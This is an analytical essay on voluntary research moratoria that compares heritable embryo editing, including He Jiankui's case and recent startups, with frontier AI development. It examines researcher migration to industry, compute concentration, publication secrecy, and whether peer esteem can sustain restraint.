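In March 2015 Paul Berg and David Baltimore, both signers of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, wrote to *Science* with Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR, and others. With Asilomar as their model, they strongly discouraged any clinical use of heritable editing while scientists and the public discussed it. In December an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed with clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

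Industry had its own reason to object to embryo editing. In *Nature* that year, Edward Lanphier, who ran the gene-editing company Sangamo, Fyodor Urnov, then a scientist there, and their colleagues argued that a public outcry over edited embryos could hold back treatments for people who were already ill.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child was born later. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a protest, and the organizers of a second summit, in Hong Kong, called the work irresponsible. Baltimore, who chaired the summit, described it as a failure of self-regulation. That seems fair. Several American scientists later said He had told them about his plans,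 and they had advised him against going ahead, but none had warned the public.

The university said that He Jiankui had been on unpaid leave since February and that it had known nothing about the experiment. It dismissed him in January 2019, after provincial investigators found that he had raised the money himself and avoided supervision. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court fined him three million yuan and sentenced him to three years in prison for "illegal medical practices", as Mullin (2025) translates the offence in *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. Two of his collaborators received lighter sentences.

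Cline had lost a grant on the advice of other scientists. He Jiankui didn't need a grant for this work, so his peers' condemnation could damage his reputation but couldn't have stopped him. A court imposed the heaviest penalty. By June 2025 he was planning a new laboratory in Austin, Texas, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Jewish World Review.

### What the companies signed in 2019

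In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a formal moratorium. They wanted each government to pledge not to permit any clinical use of embryo editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Their proposal depended on commitments from governments, whereas the 1974 letter had appealed to individual scientists.

That August, thirteen companies in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (ARM), a trade body for cell and gene therapy, signed a statement of principles. They endorsed editing somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, and said that editing embryos for clinical use was currently inappropriate.

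The companies gave up very little by signing the principles. They were developing treatments for existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could have turned regulators and investors against those treatments too. The principles are good evidence that established companies wanted to keep heritable editing out of the clinic, but not that a company will hold back when doing so means giving up a product.

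### The ten-year moratorium

The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (ARM) issued the 2025 call with the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy. ARM's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) gives their reasons: heritable editing is unsafe, few people need it, and society has reached no ethical agreement about it. ARM alone has more than 400 members, including companies, universities and patient groups. The heads of the biotechnology companies Arbor Biotechnologies and Kiji Therapeutics took part in the March meeting that led to the call, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing.

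The three bodies wanted stronger laws. They also proposed withholding academic and financial rewards, equipment and materials from researchers who proceed without approval. But the statement has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes.

The societies returned to the subject in November 2025, after the new companies had appeared. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) called for an almost purely reputational sanction, asking regulators, funders, journal editors and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone who pursued heritable editing outside established ethical and legal frameworks.

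### What the law forbids

Much of the restraint on clinical use isn't voluntary. In the United States a company needs the FDA's permission to test a new treatment on people, and since late 2015 Congress has barred the agency from considering any application that involves edited embryos. Congress renews this ban in annual spending laws and could end it by leaving the clause out.

American law does not ban privately funded embryo editing in the laboratory, but it bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos. The NIH therefore has no grants for such work that it could threaten to withdraw.

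Britain forbids clinics to implant edited embryos but licenses some laboratory research. European Union law bans clinical trials of gene therapies that alter a participant's inheritable DNA. He Jiankui broke China's rules against reproductive use, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime with a maximum sentence of seven years.

Nobody has announced another edited baby since He's case, but we can infer little from this about the effect of peer esteem, because a clinic in any of these countries would have been breaking the law. The United Arab Emirates may be an exception. Katherine Long of the *Wall Street Journal* said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that embryo editing was legal there, while USC's *Build-A-Baby* says only that the rules may be more flexible.

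### Preventive and Manhattan Genomics

Lucas Harrington announced Preventive, a San Francisco company, on October 30, 2025. He had earned his doctorate in Doudna's laboratory at Berkeley and founded Mammoth Biosciences with her and two others, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. His co-founder at Preventive, Matt Krisiloff, also runs a company that is trying to make human eggs in the laboratory. Preventive raised about $30 million from private investors, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

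Harrington says Preventive will work only on hereditary disease and will not try to produce a baby until preclinical research shows the method is safe. Long told KQED that company executives had privately claimed to have found a couple willing to take part, which Harrington denies. Her newspaper also found that Preventive was considering working in the United Arab Emirates.

Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli launched the Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, in New York in August 2025. Tie, an entrepreneur, had been in a relationship with He Jiankui. Hysolli had worked in the Harvard laboratory of the geneticist George Church, another signer of the March 2015 appeal. "We draw the line at disease prevention," Tie told NPR (2025). In October Manhattan Genomics named a team of scientific contributors, including a fertility doctor, Norbert Gleicher.

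The company closed in March 2026. Wired's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that Tie blamed a "cofounder conflict". Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company with similar plans that dated from 2024, had stopped work a few months earlier. The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces Wired's explanation that the two companies failed because of money and internal conflict.

Neither company seems to have closed because scientists disapproved of it, although disapproval may have made raising money harder. Closing Manhattan Genomics did little to advance the moratorium, because Tie announced a successor, Origin Genomics, the same month.

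Origin Genomics promised to operate only in the United States and to have an independent ethics board oversee its research. By September 2026, scientists at its New York laboratory were taking stem cells from donated embryos and testing gene editors on them, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Tie says she hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift its bar on the FDA. She also says that He Jiankui has no part in the company.

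### The founders' case

Harrington mainly argues that editing an adult's cells is difficult and usually can't reverse damage that a disease has already done, whereas an embryo has few cells and no symptoms. Embryo editing might also be cheap. In 2024 he estimated its price at a few thousand dollars, while gene therapies for existing patients often cost millions.

Tie argues that if editing proves safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it, and she cites hundreds of millions of people with inherited diseases. That number exaggerates the need, since most of their parents could have used embryo testing. The better argument is that IVF often produces too few embryos to choose from. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* describes a Californian couple who wanted three or four children. The man carries a gene for a degenerative nerve disease, and after three rounds of IVF,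 only three of their eight embryos with normal chromosomes were free of it.

Editing would be of limited help to such couples because most current methods inject CRISPR before anyone can tell which embryos are affected, so the healthy ones would face the same risks. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who advises Preventive, told Undark that editing healthy embryos could still be acceptable if the method proved safe. She compared it to giving healthy people drugs that protect them from HIV.

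Some supporters of editing think preventing disease is the wrong goal. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a conference in Berkeley in June 2025 that editing embryos to prevent disease had little benefit because so few couples need it. He said most people in the room wanted smarter babies. According to Long, Armstrong has privately imagined IVF clinics that would also improve traits such as bone density.

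Preventive and Origin both reject enhancement. Tie's article in *Trends in Genetics*, which asks for public funding and a path to clinical use, rules out enhancing intelligence. But fewer than a dozen American births a year can't sustain many companies. To earn a return, investors will presumably want companies to offer editing to couples who could use embryo testing instead, or for traits unrelated to disease.

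### Why a new company can refuse

A ten-year wait protects an established gene-therapy company's business, but a company set up to edit embryos would have nothing to sell for a decade. The societies' threats also have less effect on such a company, because exclusion from a conference or a grant program matters less to one that already has $30 million. Preventive's investors also want what the societies oppose.

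The work also does not need many people. In *Scientist (Gene Editing)*, a job advertisement, Preventive asks for a bachelor's degree, two years in biotechnology and experience of base or prime editing, and says that experience matters more than formal education. The company would also need embryologists and eventually a willing clinic, but both already exist wherever there is IVF. A moratorium therefore needs the consent of companies that do not exist yet, and the thirteen that signed in 2019 could not promise anything on their behalf.

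Urnov, now at Berkeley, told NPR that he thinks the companies are in the business of "baby improvement" and are not being honest about it. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, worries that Origin will rush, make a mistake and set back the field. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026), by the heads of Arbor Biotechnologies and ARM, repeats the call for a ten-year halt.

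The companies still found qualified people to help them. Amato advises Preventive. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who used to edit embryos at her university, left in June 2025 to help start another company, e184 Repro. Scientists in the field agree fairly widely that clinical use would be premature, but they disagree about whether a scientist should help a company prepare for it.

The companies still want scientific respectability. Manhattan Genomics advertised its advisers, and Tie needs Congress to believe her data. Outsiders also control some of the editing tools. The Broad Institute, where researchers developed base and prime editing, told Undark that its written licenses prohibit using its CRISPR technologies to modify the human germline. This restriction resembles the plan to enforce the NIH guidelines through Stanford's patent. It has a similar weakness, because a company might design an editor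 that the patents do not cover, and Origin already describes its editors as proprietary.

So far these companies have rejected the ten-year timetable, but none is known to have started a pregnancy. Origin has promised to stay in the United States, which leaves the decision with Congress and the FDA. Preventive has promised to wait for proof of safety, which is harder to check because in a country with looser rules it might be able to decide for itself when it had enough proof.

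## The move of machine learning researchers into large companies

Embryo editing takes so few people and so little equipment that someone who dislikes a moratorium can start another company. Machine learning looked similar in 2012. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet challenge, a photo-recognition contest, by a wide margin. They used a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of numerical settings to improve its answers.

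They incorporated a company that year, and Google bought it in March 2013. Google wanted the company's research on neural networks, according to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013). AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) reported that Google had not disclosed the price, and quoted Hinton as saying he was "betting on Google's team to be the epicenter of future breakthroughs". Yann LeCun of New York University later became the first director of Facebook's AI research laboratory, and Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google's cloud business.

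### What employment records show

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how many less famous researchers had made the same move. They matched the authors listed in a large database of scientific papers to the job and earnings records that American states keep for unemployment insurance. They counted someone as an AI researcher if that person had published more papers in AI and neighboring topics than in any other field, which gave them about 42,000 people to follow from 2001 to 2021. Studies that rely on publications alone lose track of researchers who stop publishing, as many do when they join a company.

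The share of these researchers working outside universities rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent by 2019. The proportion of academics who left each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent between the early 2010s and the early 2020s, and about 70 per cent of those who left had not gone back within five years.

Pay at the top diverged even more. The best-paid 1 per cent of AI researchers outside universities earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. The equivalent figures in universities were $301,000 and $392,000. The real gap is probably wider, because the records count income from stock options only after employees exercise them. Average academic pay fell by 22 per cent after inflation, though Akcigit and colleagues think this is partly because the field has taken on more doctoral students and part-time teachers. Offers have since become much larger.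 Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher.

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left academia with others who moved from one university to another, since both groups had chosen to change jobs. Three years after moving, those who had left were writing 65 per cent fewer papers a year and receiving 530 per cent more patents, relative to those who had changed universities. The percentage increase in patents is so large because few academics had patents to begin with. The chance that a researcher received any patent in a given year rose by six percentage points. The fall in papers matters more for voluntary restraint, because outsiders see much less of what these researchers are doing, which makes a breach harder to notice and a reputation harder to judge.

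These figures have two serious limits. The employment shares stop in 2019 and the pay figures in 2021, so they predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the investment that followed. "Industry" also includes every employer outside higher education, so a computer scientist who left a university for a hospital counts the same as one who left for Google, and some of those over 45 who left did go into health care. The study shows that most American AI researchers no longer work for a university, but not how many of them work on the most capable models.

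Akcigit and colleagues also argue that academics who left increasingly went to large, established companies, which they define as those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Among academics under 40, the yearly rate of moves to such companies rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent after 2017, while the rate of moves to all other employers stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues link the change to the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers described in 2017 and that improves steadily with more data and computing power. That is plausible, but their definition of an established company may account for some of the increase. Google was founded in 1998, so if a company's age is counted from its founding, Google began to qualify as established about a year after the transformer paper. Facebook, founded in 2004, would not qualify in any year of the data.

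### Whom the large companies hire

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, define industry more narrowly, as Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. They collected the online career profiles of about 150,000 people worldwide who had published at computer science conferences. Of those who finished a doctorate in 2005, about 5 per cent worked for one of the six companies three years later, while 26 per cent had tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship. For those who finished in 2020, the shares were 11 and 15 per cent.

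One explanation is that the companies were competing with universities for the same talented people. Another is that people who already wanted a company job chose to work on AI. The study tried to distinguish between these explanations using data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes rejected papers as well as accepted ones, along with the reviewers' scores. Whether a paper with middling scores is accepted is partly a matter of luck. The study covered about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, and gave extra weight to rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones in their scores, backgrounds and earlier jobs.

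By this comparison, having a paper accepted raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of the six companies over the next one to three years by two to six percentage points. The companies were therefore responding to the same evidence of ability that a university would use. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, so the companies were hiring people who did not yet have their own laboratories. Some of these researchers would otherwise have become professors and decided for themselves whether to join a moratorium, but as employees they work on what a manager has approved.

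The study's six companies include IBM but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, though the authors say they plan to revise the list. The study is good evidence that large technology companies took a growing share of new computer scientists, but weaker evidence about who now works at the frontier.

Miserocchi and colleagues also found that people published less after they moved. Five years after moving, researchers at the six companies were producing about 57 per cent fewer papers a year, relative to those who took tenure-track jobs, and 46 per cent fewer papers on AI. They estimate that this means about 1,050 AI papers are missing from the public record each year. They warn that the estimate could be too high if people publish unusually fast just before they move, to get hired, or too low if their output would otherwise have kept rising.

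It is less clear whether the remaining papers are better or worse. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies became relatively more likely to write AI papers that ranked in the most cited tenth. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers' work tended to lose novelty and impact after they moved to industry. That study used a different database and counted a wider range of employers, which may explain the disagreement.

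### New graduates since 2022

The share of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada who go to work for companies has fallen since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Among those who took jobs in industry, academia or government, the share going into industry fell from 77 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent in 2024. (A chart in the same report gives 62.75 per cent for 2024 because it also counts graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else.) The number going into industry rose slightly over that period, from 280 to 288, while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145.

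Stanford HAI thinks these figures challenge the idea that academia is suffering a brain drain. They suggest that universities can still attract young researchers, but they cover only a few hundred people a year and leave out established researchers who move later. An extra 66 academics make little difference to who can build a frontier model. Of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 87 came from industry, one came from academia alone, and five were collaborations between the two. The list comes from the research organization Epoch AI, whose staff choose models by hand for their technical advances, historical significance or citations, so it is neither a complete census nor a list of frontier models. However, the gap between industry and academia is too large to be explained by how the models were selected.

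Universities still produced 68 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2024, compared with 11 per cent for companies. But they can no longer build the most capable systems, more because they lack equipment than because they lack people.

### Why frontier work needs a large company

To train a neural network, a computer runs batches of data through it and adjusts its settings slightly after each one. A network with more settings, trained on more data, is usually more capable but needs far more arithmetic. Specialized chips do this arithmetic quickly, and a frontier model needs many thousands of them working together. According to Stanford HAI, leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in runs that can last more than 100 days.

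Somebody has to pay for all this before the model earns any money. Schneier on Security put the combined spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta on building AI tools at $380 billion in 2025, and forecast $650 billion for 2026. To train a frontier model, a university would have to raise this kind of money without customers to repay it, and raise it again for the next model. Even the salaries of star researchers are small by comparison.

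This gives managers control that the head of a biology laboratory never had over the rest of the field. A biologist who left a laboratory in 1974 could do the same experiments elsewhere with a borrowed plasmid and some enzyme. A machine learning researcher who leaves a frontier company takes a great deal of knowledge but none of the chips, so if the company decides not to train a model, employees who disagree can't train it on their own.

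The supply of chips is even more concentrated than their use. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Stanford HAI estimates that Nvidia's designs provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. In principle these two companies could enforce a pause by refusing to supply anyone who broke it, which no supplier could have done to biologists in 1974. But they make their money by selling chips, so they would probably refuse only if a government told them to, and then the restraint would no longer be voluntary.

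Although the field is concentrated in a few companies, each still has to guess what the others are training, because they withhold details of their models. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their most demanding models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

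### The contrast with biotechnology founders

Many founders of biotechnology companies kept their university posts, as Boyer did at UCSF and Gilbert at first did at Harvard. They could work at both because a university laboratory could do nearly everything a company laboratory could, until the work required growing bacteria in hundreds of liters.

Senior machine learning researchers who join companies have often kept university posts. When Google bought Hinton's company, ITBusiness.ca reported that he would remain a professor while spending time at Google's offices in Toronto and California. He became an emeritus professor that year, according to Akcigit and colleagues. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google outright. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5 per cent of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016, though their records miss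 most consulting work.

So AI professors have kept some ties with universities. But a professor who also works for Google can't choose to train a frontier model on campus instead, because only the company has the computers. Boyer and Gilbert, by contrast, each had two places where they could do an experiment, so anyone who wanted to stop them had to think about both.

In biotechnology, commercialization therefore increased the number of parties that had to agree to a restraint, because companies joined the universities. It reduced the number at the frontier of machine learning, where companies largely replaced universities. This reduction applies only to restraints on training the most capable models. A restraint on publishing a dangerous method, or on an experiment that runs on a single computer, would still need the agreement of university researchers all over the world.

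The remaining parties also have less in common than the biologists at Asilomar did. The three organizations with the most notable models in 2025 were OpenAI (19), Google (12) and the Chinese company Alibaba (11). Their researchers may read the same papers and attend the same conferences, but their managers answer to different investors and, in Alibaba's case, a different government.

### A worked example

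Having fewer parties doesn't guarantee that they will agree, because each company may lose far more by waiting than a laboratory would. These two effects can cancel out. As an invented example, suppose a moratorium needs 100 laboratories to comply, and each does so independently with probability 0.99. The probability that all of them comply is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

If the moratorium needs only five companies, but each is more tempted to refuse and complies with probability 0.80, the probability that all five comply is 0.80⁵, or about 0.33. This is slightly lower than the probability that all the laboratories comply, even though there are 95 fewer companies.

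| Necessary parties | Probability that each complies | Probability that all comply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 laboratories | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 5 companies | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 5 companies | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 5 companies | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 10 companies | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Each company replaces 20 laboratories, so to match them it has to be as reliable as all 20 together, which is a probability of 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 0.82. The first two rows are close because the expected number of refusals is one in each case, from either 1 per cent of 100 laboratories or 20 per cent of five companies.

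Nobody knows the real probabilities. The example shows only that concentration helps if companies are nearly as trustworthy as laboratories, but not if they are much less trustworthy.

The assumption that the parties decide independently leaves out how closely competing companies watch one another. If each company still complies 80 per cent of the time but four of them always copy the fifth, then all five comply 80 per cent of the time and none complies the other 20 per cent. Companies that make conditional commitments may behave a little like this, since each promises to hold back only if its rivals do.

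Rivalry can also make a company more likely to go ahead when its competitors stop, because that is when it gains most from doing so. If exactly one of the five companies always goes ahead, and each is equally likely to be the one, then each complies with probability 0.80, but the moratorium always fails. So if we know only that each company complies with probability 0.80, the chance that all five do could be anything from zero to 0.80.

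Laboratories also influence one another, with a range from zero to 0.99. In 1974 this influence probably encouraged restraint, because a biologist who saw respected colleagues stop had more reason to stop too. The effect among companies is harder to judge, because a rival's pause can reassure a company that it is safe to pause too but also gives it a chance to get ahead.

The calculation also treats compliance as a single decision. The 1974 moratorium lasted seven months, but a pause in AI development might have to last for years. If each of the five companies made an independent choice every year, the probability that all of them held back for two years would be about 0.11.

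### What could raise the number again

Employees can leave and found a rival. Sutskever, who had joined Google with Hinton's company, left to help found OpenAI in 2015. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because they wanted a company more focused on safety. Anthropic produced seven of the notable models of 2025, so any pause at the frontier now needs its consent as well as OpenAI's. People who leave a company because they think it is too reckless can therefore make it harder to arrange restraint across all companies, even if their own company would be willing to join.

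Starting a company that can compete is much harder in machine learning than it was in biotechnology because it takes far more money. Genentech began its insulin work with only $100,000 from investors. OpenAI and Anthropic both needed billions of dollars to compete, and they got much of their money and computing power from established companies (Microsoft for OpenAI, Amazon and Google for Anthropic). Established companies can also try to hire the founders back. Meta reportedly offered $250 million to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up.

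Akcigit and colleagues found no surge of young academics into newer or smaller companies before 2022. But their figures cover only departures from universities, and the founders of OpenAI's rivals have often come from other companies.

Cheaper methods could let organizations compete even if they can't afford a frontier company's computers. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. On several tests, it gets results comparable to those of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with almost 90 times fewer parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). Its developers achieved this largely by selecting and cleaning their training data more carefully. The model may not match Grok 4 overall, and the largest companies can use the same methods on bigger models. Still, if the leaders stopped for a year or two, improvements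 like these would help others catch up, and the pause could then continue only if those others joined it.

Openly released models have a similar effect. Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. This was the second most common way of releasing a notable model in 2025, after selling access through the developer's own computers. A company that is far behind can start from published weights instead of paying for the original training. It would still need the chips to train a much more capable model, so open release adds fewer parties than it might seem to the number that would have to join a pause in frontier training.

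Publishing a model's weights greatly increases the number of parties who must agree to any restraint on how people use an existing model. While a company keeps the weights to itself, it can refuse to let customers remove the model's safeguards or adapt it for a dangerous purpose. Once the weights are published, anyone with a copy can decide whether to do these things, and the company can't take the copies back.

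## Whether peer esteem still disciplines scientists employed by companies

A researcher who joins a frontier AI company has usually trained at a university and still reads the same papers as the professors who stayed there. Those professors can influence her only if she still wants their respect, if they can find out what she is doing, and if they agree on what she should not do. Economists have studied the first condition closely, mostly among biologists, and several surveys provide evidence on the second. The third matters most for a moratorium but has much less evidence.

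### What biologists give up in order to publish

If company scientists still want recognition from their field, they should accept lower pay from an employer that lets them publish. Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by surveying biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral post and had several job offers at once, then comparing the salaries that different employers had offered the same person. Comparing salaries across open and secretive companies would be misleading because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money, so publishing appears to go with higher pay.

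The sample was small, at 164 offers to 66 people, according to Williams's MIT lecture slides, *Scientific workforce* (2015). Stern recorded whether each employer allowed publishing, how strongly it encouraged publishing, and whether the biologist could continue her postdoctoral research. When he compared offers to the same person, the more scientific jobs paid less, even after he left out university posts. Economists who cite the study usually put the discount at roughly a fifth to a quarter of salary.

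The discount may understate how much scientists value publishing. Companies that let staff publish may also get better research from them, for example because outside scientists share results in return, and they may pass on some of the gain as higher pay. Williams sets out Stern's model, in which the salary offered to a scientist of ability γ is

w = γβ + γ(φb − a)S

Allowing open science lowers a scientist's pay only if she values it for its own sake more than her share of the value it adds to her work. Suppose a biologist would give up $30,000 a year to publish, and publishing makes her work worth $40,000 more, of which she gets a quarter. Her $10,000 share offsets part of the $30,000, so her salary falls by $20,000, which is less than publishing is worth to her.

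Stern's result could have other explanations. Jobs that allow publishing may be more pleasant in ways he didn't measure, although he designed the survey to reduce this problem. The biologists may also have wanted publications more to help them get their next job than to earn colleagues' respect. Peers would still have some leverage in that case, because papers help an applicant only if other researchers think well of the work.

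### Scientists who don't mind secrecy

Individual scientists differ widely from Stern's average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would have given it up without extra pay.

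According to an earlier abstract of the project, based on 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence* asked each person for the lowest salary they would accept in several hypothetical company jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. A few seemed to regard publishing as a burden. These answers are less reliable than responses to real job offers, because people could name a high salary without risking the loss of a job, but they show how much opinions varied as well as the average.

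People who wanted peer recognition asked for more money to give up publishing, as did those who had trained at leading institutions or thought themselves especially able. People who cared strongly about pay asked for less. A company that wants secrecy can therefore save money by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but it will probably get weaker scientists. This means peers have the most influence over the people a frontier AI company most wants to hire. However, those people cost more to employ even when they could publish, so their desire for recognition doesn't mean they are indifferent to money.

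*A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2011) examined a 2003 government survey of 5,018 American life scientists and physical scientists with doctorates. In universities, 81 per cent rated independence as very important, compared with 61 per cent in companies. For salary, the figures were 37 and 47 per cent. It isn't clear whether working for a company makes scientists care less about independence or companies attract scientists who already cared less about it.

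Most of this difference seems to exist from the start of scientists' careers. Among scientists who had graduated within the previous three years, 74 per cent of those in universities and 60 per cent of those in companies already rated independence very important, and the gap over salary was wider than in the whole sample. Company scientists who had graduated longer ago cared less about pay than recent graduates did, which does not fit well with the idea that commerce gradually corrupts people. However, they also belonged to an older generation, and a single survey can't separate the effects of age and generation. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, likewise found that PhD students who preferred industry already had a weaker taste for science and more interest in salary.

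This sorting protects peer esteem only while the people who care most about it can stay in universities. In machine learning, most researchers had left universities by 2019, and anyone who wants to work on the most capable models has little choice of employer. Frontier AI companies therefore probably employ many people who would have been professors in another field and who still want their peers' esteem. But company scientists in the 2003 survey earned only about $25,000 a year more than academics, whereas for the best-paid AI researchers the gap exceeds $1 million. Nobody has repeated Stern's comparison with offers that large.

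### Secrecy among biologists with company ties

David Blumenthal, a health policy researcher at Harvard, spent two decades surveying university biologists about their dealings with companies. In the first results, which he published with Gluck, Louis and another colleague in 1986, biotechnology researchers with industry funding were much more likely than others to report that their work had produced trade secrets, and more likely to have considered commercial value when choosing projects.

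A larger survey in 1995 covered 2,052 faculty members in the life and health sciences at the 50 American universities that did the most research. About 28 per cent received some industry funding. Of these, 14.5 per cent said their work had produced trade secrets, compared with 4.7 per cent of the others. Thirty-five per cent of those with industry funding had taken commercial considerations into account when choosing topics, compared with 14 per cent of those without.

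*Managing the Triple Helix in the Life Sciences*, an essay by the Harvard group in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that researchers with industry funding had published an average of 14.6 peer-reviewed articles in three years, compared with 10.1 for those without it. Their higher output makes secrecy harder to notice, since a colleague looking at a long list of papers would have no reason to think anything was missing.

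Delays were more common than trade secrets. A review of research contracts, *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, cites a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists in which a fifth had held back a publication for over six months. Of that fifth, 28 per cent (about 6 per cent of the whole sample) had done so to slow the spread of results that they or their sponsor didn't want known. Blumenthal (1997) concluded that withholding results was not widespread but was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial faculty.

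A later survey of 2,893 life scientists found a much higher figure. According to Bioethics Today's *Research Secrecy Revealed*, 44 per cent of the geneticists had withheld information in some form. The definition was broad and included avoiding a subject in casual conversation, which scientists had always done to protect a lead over rivals.

Blumenthal and his colleagues warned in 1986 that their data could not show that industry funding caused the secrecy. Companies may prefer to fund people who already work on patentable subjects. The journalist Daniel Greenberg interviewed researchers and administrators from more than twenty universities in 2004 and 2005. He points out in *Science for Sale* that surveys that count everyone with an industry connection combine intense involvement with links as slight as an annual lecture. If so, the surveys may understate the effect of close ties.

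Company scientists have less choice about what to publish than university scientists, who mostly decide for themselves. In the 2003 survey that Sauermann and Stephan used, 38 per cent of company scientists had published nothing in five years, compared with 8 per cent of academics. Secrecy explains only part of this gap, because over 90 per cent of the company scientists did applied research or development, some of which nobody would expect to see in a journal.

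Secrecy in biology may not be a good guide to secrecy in computing. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a survey of about a thousand trainees, concluded that secrecy was a worse problem in the life sciences than in computer science. But the survey predates the commercial boom in machine learning, which has given computer scientists much more to keep secret.

### Publication controls at AI companies

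Google DeepMind built its reputation partly on published research and used the prospect of publishing to attract academics. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing interviews with current and former researchers, reported that the company had made publishing considerably harder. Papers on generative AI that managers considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several people before they could release anything. They said the company was most reluctant to publish methods that competitors could use or results that made its Gemini models look bad. One former researcher said that being unable to publish could ruin a research career. The company said it continued to publish and to support its researchers' work.

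OpenAI's caution seems to have extended to research about the effects of its products. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that people familiar with the company thought it had become reluctant to publish findings about harm to the economy. OpenAI disputed this. Both reports depend largely on unnamed sources, some of whom had left unhappily, but they are consistent with the finding that researchers publish far fewer papers after moving to a company.

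The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, is a more systematic measure. It scores large AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, testing and use. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Some of the latest fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition added new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so its scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. The differences between companies are more informative. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, which suggests that developers can disclose far more than most do. IBM has less to lose from openness because it sells mainly to businesses that want to know where a model came from, and it is not racing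 to build the most capable one.

How much this secrecy matters depends on what companies have agreed not to do. If a company broke a promise not to release a certain kind of model, anyone could see the breach because the model would be on sale. But if it had agreed not to train such a model at all, a breach might stay hidden for months while the company tested the model or used it internally. News of the insulin breach at UCSF got out through gossip, but AI companies can bind their staff with confidentiality agreements.

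### Esteem for good work and esteem for holding back

Nearly all of these studies measure whether scientists want their peers to admire their discoveries. A moratorium depends on peers admiring scientists for research they choose not to do, and even a scientist who cares a great deal about being admired for discoveries may never expect to be admired for restraint.

The desire for peer esteem can even work against restraint. An AI researcher who wants other researchers to admire her has a strong reason to build the most impressive model in the field and describe it at a conference, and she loses that chance if her company pauses. Stern's biologists gave up salary so that they could make their work public, and they would have lost the same reward if they had been asked to forgo the work altogether. His result is good evidence that peers can influence company scientists, but it doesn't show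 whether they would use that influence to encourage restraint.

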